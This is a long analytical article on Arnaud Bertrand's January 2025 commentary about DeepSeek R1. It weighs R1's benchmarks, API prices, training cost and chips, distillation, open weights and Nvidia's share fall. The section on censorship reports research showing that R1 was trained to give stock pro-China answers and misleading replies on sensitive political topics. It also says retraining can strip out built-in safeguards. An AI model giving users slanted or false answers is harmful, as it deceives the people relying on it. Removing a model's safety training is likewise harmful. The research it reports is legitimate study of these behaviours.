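# Arnaud Bertrand's January 2025 commentary on DeepSeek R1

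## Who is Arnaud Bertrand, and what did he say about DeepSeek?

Arnaud Bertrand is a French entrepreneur who comments on China and world politics on the social network X. In January 2025 he wrote several posts about DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, and its new model R1. He also gave an interview about the model on a day when American technology shares fell steeply. He argued that DeepSeek had matched the best model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at a small fraction of the price, and that by giving the model away it threatened OpenAI's business. He added that American restrictions on chip sales to China had backfired, because they had pushed Chinese engineers to do more with less.

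Bertrand first became known for HouseTrip, an online holiday rental service. The travel news site Skift (2012) reported that the company had just raised $40 million and was pushing Airbnb into second place in Europe. TripAdvisor later bought it, according to American Affairs' author page *Arnaud Bertrand*, and he went on to found Me & Qi, a website about traditional Chinese medicine. His essay for American Affairs, "How China Defeated Poverty", opens with a quotation that ranks the Chinese as the best governed people in the world, and he remarks that readers today would attribute such words to a "China apologist". Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, featured him in 2022 as a foreign entrepreneur with experience of the country. He describes himself as an entrepreneur who tweets too much. His public record is in web businesses and commentary, not AI research, and he based what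 he wrote about DeepSeek mostly on public prices and test scores.

### DeepSeek and the events of January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng cofounded in 2015 and that used AI in its trading strategies. Fortune (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors in 2021 as a side project, before the United States limited their export to China, and launched DeepSeek in 2023. By 2022 High-Flyer had 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Upstart Chinese AI company DeepSeek's founder started out as a low-key hedge fund entrepreneur*. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek* that even China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024.

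Liang controls nearly all of DeepSeek and for years refused outside money, so in January 2025 the company had no venture investors waiting for a return. But by the spring of 2026 it was in talks to raise up to $7.35 billion, with a Chinese state chip fund as lead investor (Fortune, 2026), and The Information's Jing Yang has reported that a round of more than $7 billion closed. DeepSeek's 2026 models belong to its V4 series, which the software developer Willison (2026) described as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".

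The events Bertrand commented on began in late December 2024, when DeepSeek released a language model named V3. In its technical report, the company put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million. A training run is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. The figure covers only the rental value of the chips for the final run, not earlier experiments, salaries or hardware purchases. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* lists those chips as 2,048 Nvidia H800s.

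Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers because of export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The H800 is a version of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of that generation, with slower links between chips to comply with the first of these rules.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Appleton (2025), in *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts*, told non-specialist readers that this technique greatly improves the answers, and called OpenAI's o1 the best reasoning model at the time. o1 was therefore the natural model to compare R1 with.

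Developers could download R1 or pay to use it through DeepSeek's API (application programming interface). R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone may copy, run and alter its trained parameters, and its MIT licence also allows commercial use. Bertrand, like many others, called it "open source", but Nature reported at the time that it was not fully open source because DeepSeek had not published the training data. The API lets a developer's software send text to a model on DeepSeek's computers and get text back. Companies charge for this per million tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Bertrand compared DeepSeek's API prices with OpenAI's.

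On the afternoon of 21 January, President Trump announced Stargate, a private venture to build AI data centres in the United States at a cost of up to $500 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stood beside him at the White House with the heads of SoftBank and Oracle (photograph in McKenna, 2025). The LessWrong post *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* traces the rise of DeepSeek's phone app from its release on 11 January to first place in Apple's US store, which it held on Monday 27 January. By seven that morning in New York, CNN (2025) was reporting that stock futures were falling sharply over fears about Chinese AI. Nvidia fell 17 percent that day, and the New Zealand technology journalist Bill Bennett noted that no company had ever lost more shareholder value.

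### The post of 21 January

Bertrand published his best-known post at 14:23 UTC on 21 January, one day after R1 came out. This was some hours before the Stargate announcement and six days before the market fell, so he was writing about the product and its price rather than explaining the crash.

Bertrand wrote that most people did not realise how bad the news was for OpenAI. He said DeepSeek had a model that equalled or beat o1 "on various benchmarks" (standard tests for comparing models) and charged 3 percent of the price. He compared it to a phone as good as an iPhone that sold for $30 instead of $1,000. He added that customers could also avoid DeepSeek's API and run the model themselves, which OpenAI did not offer. He expected OpenAI's customers to start asking why they were paying thirty times more. He also expected services that had been too expensive to build to become viable, such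 as one that summarises books or one that scans a company's code for security flaws every day. He turned to politics only in the last paragraph, where he claimed that US restrictions had backfired by forcing a Chinese company to build something more efficient, and ended with the saying that pressure creates diamonds.

The phone comparison may not have been his own. In *China's DeepSeek may have just upended the economics of AI* (2025), published the same day, the market-news site investingLive asked readers to imagine a $30 rival appearing days after the $999 iPhone X. It is unclear which came first.

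The post spread well beyond X, largely because people pasted its text elsewhere. On 27 January, NoSpotOfGround (2025), a user of the discussion site Lemmy, copied the full text "for those trying to avoid Twitter". The copy includes the post's view count at the time, 932,300. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it to the end was certainly smaller. The Lemmy discussion received 661 points, the site's measure of readers' approval.

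Three days earlier, *How The Chinese Beat Trump And OpenAI* (2025), an article on the political blog Moon of Alabama, had introduced Bertrand's post as a "death call for OpenAI", a phrase he had not used. The blogger quoted only the opening paragraphs, leaving out the worked examples and the passage on US restrictions. He made the case about restrictions himself, drawing on a Forbes article. He thus presented Bertrand's post as evidence of OpenAI's ruin, within a broader story about American decline. He also dated R1 to the same day as Stargate, when it had come out the day before. Some readers objected, including a commenter who wrote that OpenAI's next model, o3, was about to appear and that R1 would look less interesting within a month.

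### "How will OpenAI make money?"

In his other long post, Bertrand, writing as RnaudBertrand, addressed a question many people were asking at the time, which was how DeepSeek could make money from a model it gave away. He wrote that the right question was how OpenAI would make money. The surviving copy is undated, but it mentions half a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and "these past few days", so he must have written it after the Stargate announcement, probably before the end of January.

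Bertrand argued that OpenAI has to earn a return on enormous data centres, while DeepSeek offers a similar product free and has no such investment to recover. If enough projects build on DeepSeek's model, it becomes the industry standard, and because its smaller versions run on personal computers, users supply much of the hardware. OpenAI can cut its prices, which makes the data centres harder to pay for, or try to stay ahead with better models, but DeepSeek, he said, has a record of matching those within "days or weeks". He compared OpenAI to IBM in the late 1970s, watching the personal computer arrive, and DeepSeek to guerrillas who choose ground where the enemy's firepower becomes a liability.

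Bertrand hedged parts of his forecast, allowing that only a fraction of the $500 billion might materialise, that the most powerful models still needed large infrastructure, and that DeepSeek's plan merely seemed to be starting to work. His account of the plan itself is weaker. He wrote that making OpenAI's model obsolete was "probably exactly the point" of DeepSeek's strategy, but offered no evidence of what the company intended. Liang had given reasons for openness in an interview the year before, which the newsletter ARPU's *Tech Weekly* (2025) quoted that same week. He said that secrecy protects a lead only for a while, and that DeepSeek's strength would lie in the know-how and culture it built along the way. This is compatible with Bertrand's reading, but in that passage Liang was describing how his own company would grow and expressed no aim of destroying a rival's business.

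### The interview

Bertrand made the remarks on training cost and Nvidia's shares in an interview for a current-affairs programme, not in either of these posts. The interview is transcribed in GoTranscript's *DeepSeek's AI Model Challenges U.S. Tech Giants (Full Transcript)*, which gives neither the date nor the programme's name. The transcript renders DeepSeek as "DeepSea" at one point, ChatGPT as "ChargePT", and a business "moat" as "mode", so its exact wording may be unreliable. Details in the conversation point to 27 January as the date. Bertrand mentions that Nvidia is down 12 percent "today" and that DeepSeek's app has reached first place, and one of the hosts brings up the dispute between Trump and Colombia, which was in the news that morning.

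Bertrand began with the sequence of releases and the low cost of training V3. He got the order slightly wrong, placing o1 after V3 when OpenAI had released o1 first. He also strengthened his claim about R1's quality. On 21 January he had said that it matched or beat o1 on "various" benchmarks, but six days later he said it did so on almost all of them.

Much of the conversation was about why a Chinese company had managed this. One host repeated a remark by the writer Matt Stoller that DeepSeek made the American industry look Soviet. Bertrand did not quite accept the comparison. He said American companies had had it too easy, with perhaps too much funding for their own good, while Chinese companies worked under constraints and had to find better methods. He gave the same explanation for the fall in share prices, saying that investors had assumed more compute (the calculation that goes into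 a model, which requires chips and power) would always produce better models, and that DeepSeek had undermined that assumption with better software.

The hosts then played a clip of Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, who said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. Bertrand declined to take a side. He said DeepSeek had published a detailed paper, and researchers could follow its method and see whether they got the same result. On the quality of R1, he cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had called it one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen in a post on X three days earlier. Bertrand thought Andreessen "slightly more of a neutral party" than Altman. That is fair, but Andreessen is a venture capitalist who backs AI start-ups, so he has his own reasons to welcome a free model.

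The hosts also raised a theory about talent from Bertrand's posts. In the United States, many of the best technical graduates go into finance, whereas the Chinese government had capped pay in that industry, and DeepSeek was the side project of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Bertrand called this an interesting coincidence, and the dates suggest that it was little more. By his account, the crackdown came less than a year before DeepSeek's release, which puts it in 2024. Liang had been buying chips since 2021 and had founded the company in 2023, so the crackdown cannot have prompted the project, though it may have made hiring easier. Trading profits also helped pay for DeepSeek, which complicates the idea that finance only drains talent away from research. The Manila Bulletin put High-Flyer's assets at $8 billion, even after losses when regulators acted against computerised trading.

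Towards the end, a host asked whether there was a legitimate reason to keep AI closed, given the risks to jobs and the possibility of systems more intelligent than people. Bertrand said he saw more drawbacks in the closed model because it let a small group of billionaires, whom the public could not control, make decisions about a disruptive technology. He gave the example of censorship. DeepSeek's own website censors its answers because Chinese law requires it, but anyone can download the model and retune it, even to produce propaganda against China, while users who dislike OpenAI's restrictions cannot change them. This is an advantage of open weights, but it only addresses who controls AI, and the host had also asked about dangers that exist whoever controls it. Bertrand did not discuss the risk that people with bad intentions could also retune an open model.

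### The post about Sam Altman

On 28 January, the day after the crash, Bertrand posted a video of Altman in India in 2023. An investor in the audience had asked whether three very good engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman had replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the large general models on which other products are built. Bertrand found this "pretty hilarious in retrospect". Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless' competing* (2025) named Bertrand and quoted more of Altman's answer. Altman had gone on to say that it was the questioner's job to try anyway and that he believed both things, then repeated that he thought the attempt "pretty hopeless". Bertrand's summary left out the part about trying anyway, which made the answer sound more arrogant than it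 was, though the video he posted included it.

Altman returned to India a week later. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable* reported that, at an event with the country's IT minister on 5 February, he said the remark had perhaps been taken out of context. He said he had been speaking about a particular moment, and that he still thought staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive.

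## Were his figures on quality, price and training cost right?

Most of the figures Bertrand quoted were accurate, and his price calculations were correct almost to the cent. His mistakes were mainly in his comparisons. The most serious was between the cost of a single DeepSeek training run and everything OpenAI spends in a year.

### Quality

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as a model with "performance on par with OpenAI-o1". The scores are in the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which lists R1's results on 21 measures. It has results for o1 on only eleven of them:

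| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| DROP | Reasoning about a text | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces, percentile | Programming contests | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Codeforces, rating | Programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
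| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was ahead in five rows and o1 in six. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same tally. But the two Codeforces rows report the same contests in two ways, so if they are counted as one test, each model leads in five.

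Most of R1's leads are tiny. Its 0.6-point lead on AIME 2024, which has thirty questions, amounts to about a fifth of one question. Some of o1's leads are much larger, at 4 points on PhD-level science, 8 on Aider and 17 on SimpleQA. R1 equalled o1 at mathematics and contest programming but did worse on factual questions and one kind of practical coding. Bertrand's phrase "various benchmarks", from his post, fits these results, but "almost all", from his interview, is too strong because R1 was clearly behind on three of the ten tests.

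DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports rather than testing the model itself, because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China. The two companies may have set up the tests differently. Test questions may also have leaked into R1's training data. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the removal of about six million suspect texts from the mathematics data alone. DeepSeek conceded that its filter could not catch paraphrased questions, and that this might affect tests published before 2024.

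The revised paper also reports a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website outside DeepSeek's control where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, after the site adjusted for length and formatting, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model. That supports Bertrand's general point, though votes on everyday questions are weak evidence of how well a model answers difficult ones.

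Customers also had to consider features that these tests do not measure. According to OpenAI's *o1* page, o1 accepted images, could call functions in a developer's own software and could return answers in a fixed data format. R1 handled only text, and DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 was worse than V3 at function calls and formatted output. A business that depended on those features had a reason to keep paying OpenAI.

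### Price

Bertrand's arithmetic on price was correct. He used the companies' public prices for input, the text a customer sends to the model, which were $15 per million tokens for OpenAI's o1 and $0.55 for DeepSeek's R1. At those prices, a book of 120,000 tokens, which he took as the average length, would cost $1.80 to process with o1 and just under 7 cents with R1. In his second example, scanning a company's 4 million tokens of code once would cost $60 with o1 and $2.20 with R1, and scanning it every day for a year would cost $21,900 and $803 respectively.

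Bertrand rounded the ratio in DeepSeek's favour. He put R1's price at 3 percent of its competitor's, or "30X" cheaper, but $0.55 is 3.7 percent of $15, which makes R1 about 27 times cheaper. Both companies discounted input that their servers had recently processed, and the gap there was wider, at $0.14 against $7.50, or about 54 times.

He left out the price of output, the text the model writes. Output cost $60 per million tokens for o1 and $2.19 for R1, about four times the input price in each case. Reasoning models write a lot before they answer, and DeepSeek charged the same rate for the reasoning as for the answer, according to a copy of its February 2025 price page in Apidog's *Models & Pricing*.

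The revised *DeepSeek-R1* describes training examples that average about 5,400 tokens, a rough guide to output length. If each model wrote that much to summarise a book, the bill would rise to $2.12 at OpenAI and about 8 cents at DeepSeek. For a short question, the output would make up nearly the whole bill.

The omission barely changes his ratio if both models produce the same number of tokens, because the output prices also differ by a factor of 27. But if R1 needed twice as many tokens as o1 to solve a problem, its price advantage on output would fall by half, and DeepSeek admitted that R1 sometimes reasoned too long about simple questions.

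The limit on request length was a more practical problem for his examples. DeepSeek's API accepted at most 64,000 tokens at a time, according to a copy of its guide in Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, so his average book would not have fitted. A developer would have had to split it into at least two parts, summarise each and combine the summaries. o1 accepted 200,000 tokens, enough for the whole book. The 4 million tokens of code would have taken about 20 requests with o1 and more than 60 with R1. Splitting adds little to the cost, but a model given code in small pieces may miss a security flaw that depends on two distant parts of it.

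Customers who ran the model on their own hardware could avoid DeepSeek's limit. V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, can handle 128,000 tokens, just enough for the book and a short answer.

### The cost of the training run

In the interview Bertrand said that DeepSeek had trained V3 for only $5.5 million. He was right about the amount, and right to attach it to V3 rather than R1. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the work into three stages, measured in hours of use of one H800 chip:

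- 2,664,000 hours of pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text;
- 119,000 hours to extend the length of text it can handle;
- 5,000 hours of post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant.

The total is 2.788 million hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million.

Outsiders cannot audit the hours, but they can check whether the figure is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

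6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip over the pre-training hours. The H800 is rated at roughly 1,000 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used for most of the work. The run therefore required between a sixth and a third of the rated speed. A competent team can achieve that, so hidden chips aren't needed to explain the run.

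The figure excludes earlier experiments, as DeepSeek openly said, and also appears to exclude the training of a model that V3 learned from. During post-training, DeepSeek used an early model from the R1 series to help teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 hours in the table can hardly cover that model's training too.

Bertrand then compared DeepSeek's $5.5 million figure with OpenAI's budget. "I think OpenAI spends $5 billion a year, so 100 times less basically", he said, according to GoTranscript. The actual ratio is about 900 to 1. The larger mistake was comparing the two figures, because OpenAI's annual spending covers staff, experiments, several models and the computers that serve hundreds of millions of users, while DeepSeek's figure is the cost of renting chips for one training run.

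Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, offered a better comparison that same week. In an essay arguing for export controls, he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of roughly V3's class, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. As a competitor, he had an interest in making DeepSeek's achievement look smaller. If he was right, V3 was several times cheaper to train than a comparable American model, partly because it came out months later and the cost of reaching a given level of quality was falling quickly throughout the industry.

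The cost of turning V3 into R1 became public only in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek put it at 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000. Of this, $82,000 was for R1 itself, $10,000 for preparing training examples and $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental model that came before R1. Adding V3's cost brings the total to about $5.9 million, so the figure Bertrand gave in January was also close to the combined cost of both models. The $294,000 again leaves out preparatory work, which DeepSeek did with a smaller model on Nvidia's older A100 chips.

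### DeepSeek's chips

Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which the hosts played to Bertrand, does not contradict the training figure. V3's training run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. A company with 50,000 could have used 4 percent of them for that run and the rest for experiments and serving customers.

Wang gave no evidence in the clip. At the end of January, the research firm SemiAnalysis supported part of his claim. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions that Nvidia had made for China. It also estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips over its history. These were analysts' estimates, not figures from DeepSeek's accounts, but unlike the $5.6 million, they indicate how much a company must spend before it can train such a model.

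Repeating the work from DeepSeek's paper, as Bertrand suggested in reply, would test only part of the dispute. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, and a laboratory with enough money could train a similar model and measure the chip hours. An exact repeat is impossible because DeepSeek has not published its training data. Even a perfect repeat would show only that 2,048 chips were enough, not how many DeepSeek owned, how it acquired them or how many failed runs came first. Only purchase records or an inspection could settle that, so Bertrand was wise not to take a side.

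### "Better algorithms"

Bertrand did not say which "better algorithms" he meant when he explained DeepSeek's success, but the company's reports describe its methods in detail.

The largest saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small routing component chooses eight experts in each layer that contains them, so the model uses only 37 billion parameters. Using all 671 billion for every token would take about 18 times as much calculation.

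It is hard to stop the router from overusing a few experts. Earlier designs penalised the model for this during training, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead makes busy experts slightly less likely to receive the next tokens after each training step.

The experts sit on different chips, and data has to travel between them over the H800's slow links. DeepSeek found that its chips would take about as long to move data as to calculate. Its engineers wrote a schedule to have the chips do both at once, and they limited each token to at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines.

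A second method reduces memory use. As a language model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token for later reference, and with long texts this data fills the chip's memory. V3 compresses the data. This makes long answers cheaper to produce, which matters for a reasoning model and probably helps to explain R1's low price.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the speed in theory, but 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, and one unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the others. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

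R1's ability to reason came from reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. DeepSeek used problems with answers that a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. R1-Zero wrote sixteen answers to each question. The training program then compared each answer's score with the others:

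advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If four of the sixteen answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the program adjusts the model to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method doesn't need another large model to estimate how good each answer is, as the usual method does. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew much longer. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to make R1.

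"Better algorithms" is a fair description of this work, but DeepSeek did not invent all of it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute, traces mixture of experts in language models back to a Google translation system of 2020 and concludes that V3's design was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek refined such existing ideas and made them work together at very large scale.

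The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* was also more cautious than Bertrand about what this meant for compute. It said that further advances in intelligence might still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Another explanation some critics gave for the low cost was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In late January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way, while DeepSeek's licence allows it for R1.

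An experiment in DeepSeek's own paper shows how much distillation can achieve. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba in two ways. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when trained instead on examples produced with R1. If DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models in the same way, OpenAI would have borne part of the cost of R1.

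In the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such text in the final phase of pre-training. This statement doesn't cover post-training, when companies usually distil models. For that stage, the paper describes examples from DeepSeek's own models and human annotators, which outsiders cannot verify without the data.

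The dates support DeepSeek on one point. V3's training text ends in July 2024, and OpenAI released the first preview of o1 that September. V3 could therefore have learned the style and knowledge of older OpenAI models from stray web pages, but not o1's reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1's full chain of thought from users, which made it hard to copy directly.

In February 2026, Anthropic more specifically accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for training. This makes it harder to believe that DeepSeek relied on ingenuity alone in its later work. But Anthropic's report concerned Claude rather than o1, and it did not establish that distillation contributed to R1.

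## Did a free model undermine OpenAI and Nvidia?

Bertrand's boldest claims were that a free model like R1 would take the profit out of OpenAI's business and that it had discredited the belief in ever more computing power that supported Nvidia's share price. Neither company has suffered as much as those claims suggest. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has nearly tripled since R1 came out, and OpenAI's has grown even faster, though OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns.

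### What the licence allows

R1's MIT licence lets people sell the model or build it into a closed product, as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text. For the earlier V2 and V3, DeepSeek had put only the code under the MIT licence, as a user pointed out in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*. The models themselves had DeepSeek's own licence, which forbade some uses, including military ones.

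DeepSeek did not release the training data, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data DeepSeek used. This hardly matters to a business that wants a cheap model, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what the model has learned to leave out.

### Does the censorship come from hosting in China?

Bertrand attributed the censorship on DeepSeek's website to hosting in China, and he was partly right. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on the servers behind DeepSeek's official app, which monitor questions and answers and intervene on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan. Downloaded copies of R1 don't include those filters, but DeepSeek also trained the model itself to avoid such subjects, and downloaded copies retain the effects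 of that training.

Early tests gave mixed results. In an informal test in January 2025, an older DeepSeek model running on a laptop answered a question about 1989 that the company's website refused to answer. A DeepSeek model on a European cloud service also refused to answer it, although no Chinese server was involved.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that the downloadable R1 censors heavily. The researchers asked it thirty questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. It censored every answer on 66 of them, and the lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward. It rarely refused outright. In a larger set of about 10,000 questions that R1 censored, 97 percent of the answers were stock passages favourable to China, produced without the model's usual reasoning.

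V3 censored only 13 percent of that larger set when the researchers ran it on Microsoft's cloud. The comparison is biased in V3's favor because they had chosen questions that R1 failed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that DeepSeek added most of the censorship during R1's own training.

The six smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 censored at most 0.3 percent of the same questions. The test counted only refusals and stock answers, so it could have missed subtler falsehoods. Still, these were the only versions that could run on an ordinary home computer, and someone who tried "DeepSeek" at home could easily conclude that only the website was censored.

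Chinese law probably explains much of the censorship, as Bertrand said, but the law applies to training as well as to servers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules from 2023 that require companies to screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 political questions, repeating each question a hundred times. When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. DeepSeek's model also had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, about 22 percent. These figures combine the effects of a model's weights and its hosting.

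Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, could not fully separate the two either. They did find that Chinese models, including open-weight ones, refused requests about political activity in China more often than identical requests about a foreign or invented country. The models were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help criticise the government, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not produce this pattern, which matches what researchers know of the Chinese state's censorship.

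Bertrand's claim that anyone could retune the model was better supported. Within a month of R1's release, the American search company Perplexity had retrained it and published the result as *R1 1776*. Its engineers identified about 300 censored subjects and used 40,000 prompts to retrain the model. Perplexity reported that the retrained model was as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original, and Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers to their 10,000 questions.

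But the retrained model was not always more accurate. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer most of the questions, then had two OpenAI models judge which answers were more factual. They chose the original R1's answers in about 60 percent of cases. In one example, R1 1776 had wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tried many ways of getting truthful answers from Chinese open-weight models. Several helped, and the best of them also worked on R1, but none removed every false answer.

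"Anyone" was also too broad, because retraining a model as large as R1 takes a cluster of data-centre chips. Most users depend on a company like Perplexity to retrain the model and share the result. Such companies can at least retrain R1, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done with o1.

### Closed models, open models and risk

Bertrand preferred open models to ones controlled by a few billionaires, and he felt "more reassured" if anyone could have a say in how AI developed.

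The licence lets people who download R1 control their own copy, but it gives them no say in what DeepSeek trains next. Liang also controls DeepSeek more completely than Altman controls OpenAI.

A more serious objection is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A company that runs a closed model can fix a flaw, bar a user or withdraw the model, but copies of an open model stay in circulation even if someone finds a dangerous use for it. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards, much as Perplexity removed the censorship. Naseh and colleagues distinguish R1's refusals on Chinese politics from those it shares with American models, such as refusals on weapons and cyberattacks. Retraining can weaken both kinds. DeepSeek itself warned in its revised paper on R1 that further training could compromise a public model's built-in protections.

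The case for openness depends on what a model can help people do, and it was easier to make for R1 in January 2025 than it would be for a much more capable model. Bertrand's worry about concentrated power is still valid, and keeping models closed doesn't address it.

### The argument about OpenAI's data centres

Bertrand's forecast that OpenAI's data centres would become a liability relied partly on the small versions of DeepSeek's model that run on home computers. DeepSeek made these by training other companies' models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, rather than by shrinking R1 itself. R1 takes up about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and the best gaming cards of the time had 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen version fits on those cards, since it needs about 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a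 byte per parameter. That version came close to R1 on the AIME mathematics test, but the smallest one scored only 28.9 percent. Home users could therefore run a model that was good at mathematics, but not the one Bertrand had compared with o1.

Bertrand also treated Stargate's $500 billion as OpenAI's own bet, although OpenAI shared the risk with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment fund MGX. The partners planned to spend $100 billion at first and the rest over four years, and they could slow down if demand was lower than expected. This weakens his argument but does not refute it, since OpenAI was to be the main customer and would have to earn enough to pay for the computing power.

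Bertrand's claim that DeepSeek caught up within "days or weeks" was true only if counted from the full release of o1, which came out between six and seven weeks before R1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1, and V3 took about seven months to reach the level of GPT-4o.

The comparison with IBM is better than it looks if it is made over a longer period. IBM's revenue kept growing through the 1980s, after personal computers had arrived, and its huge losses came only in the early 1990s. If OpenAI is in IBM's position, two good years are weak evidence that it is safe. A company can also lose its hold on a growing market. IBM sold personal computers itself and set the standard for them, but much of the profit went to its suppliers, Microsoft and Intel.

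### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Financial Times figures cited in The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The selling extended well beyond chipmakers. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that by mid-afternoon the power company Constellation had lost 20 percent and its rival Vistra more than a quarter. Both had benefited from expected demand from data centres.

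Bertrand said DeepSeek had "kind of destroyed" investors' faith in compute. He had just looked at his own portfolio and found it "quite depressing", so he was apparently losing money because of news he welcomed.

Bertrand explained the mood of the market well but conflated two ideas. DeepSeek had shown that a model of a given quality needed less compute than many people thought, but not that more compute would no longer produce better models. A laboratory that used DeepSeek's methods with ten times the chips could still expect to do better than DeepSeek.

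Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied on X that cheaper AI would lead people to use far more of it. He invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. If the price falls to a twenty-seventh, as in Bertrand's comparison of R1 with o1, total spending rises only if use grows more than 27-fold.

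Bertrand's own example shows growth on that scale, even though it sounds unlikely. A company that scanned its code once a month with o1, at $60 a scan, would spend $720 a year. If the lower price persuaded it to scan every day with R1, it would spend $803 a year. Bertrand predicted this kind of new use in his first post, on 21 January, so that post already contained the best argument against the panic six days later.

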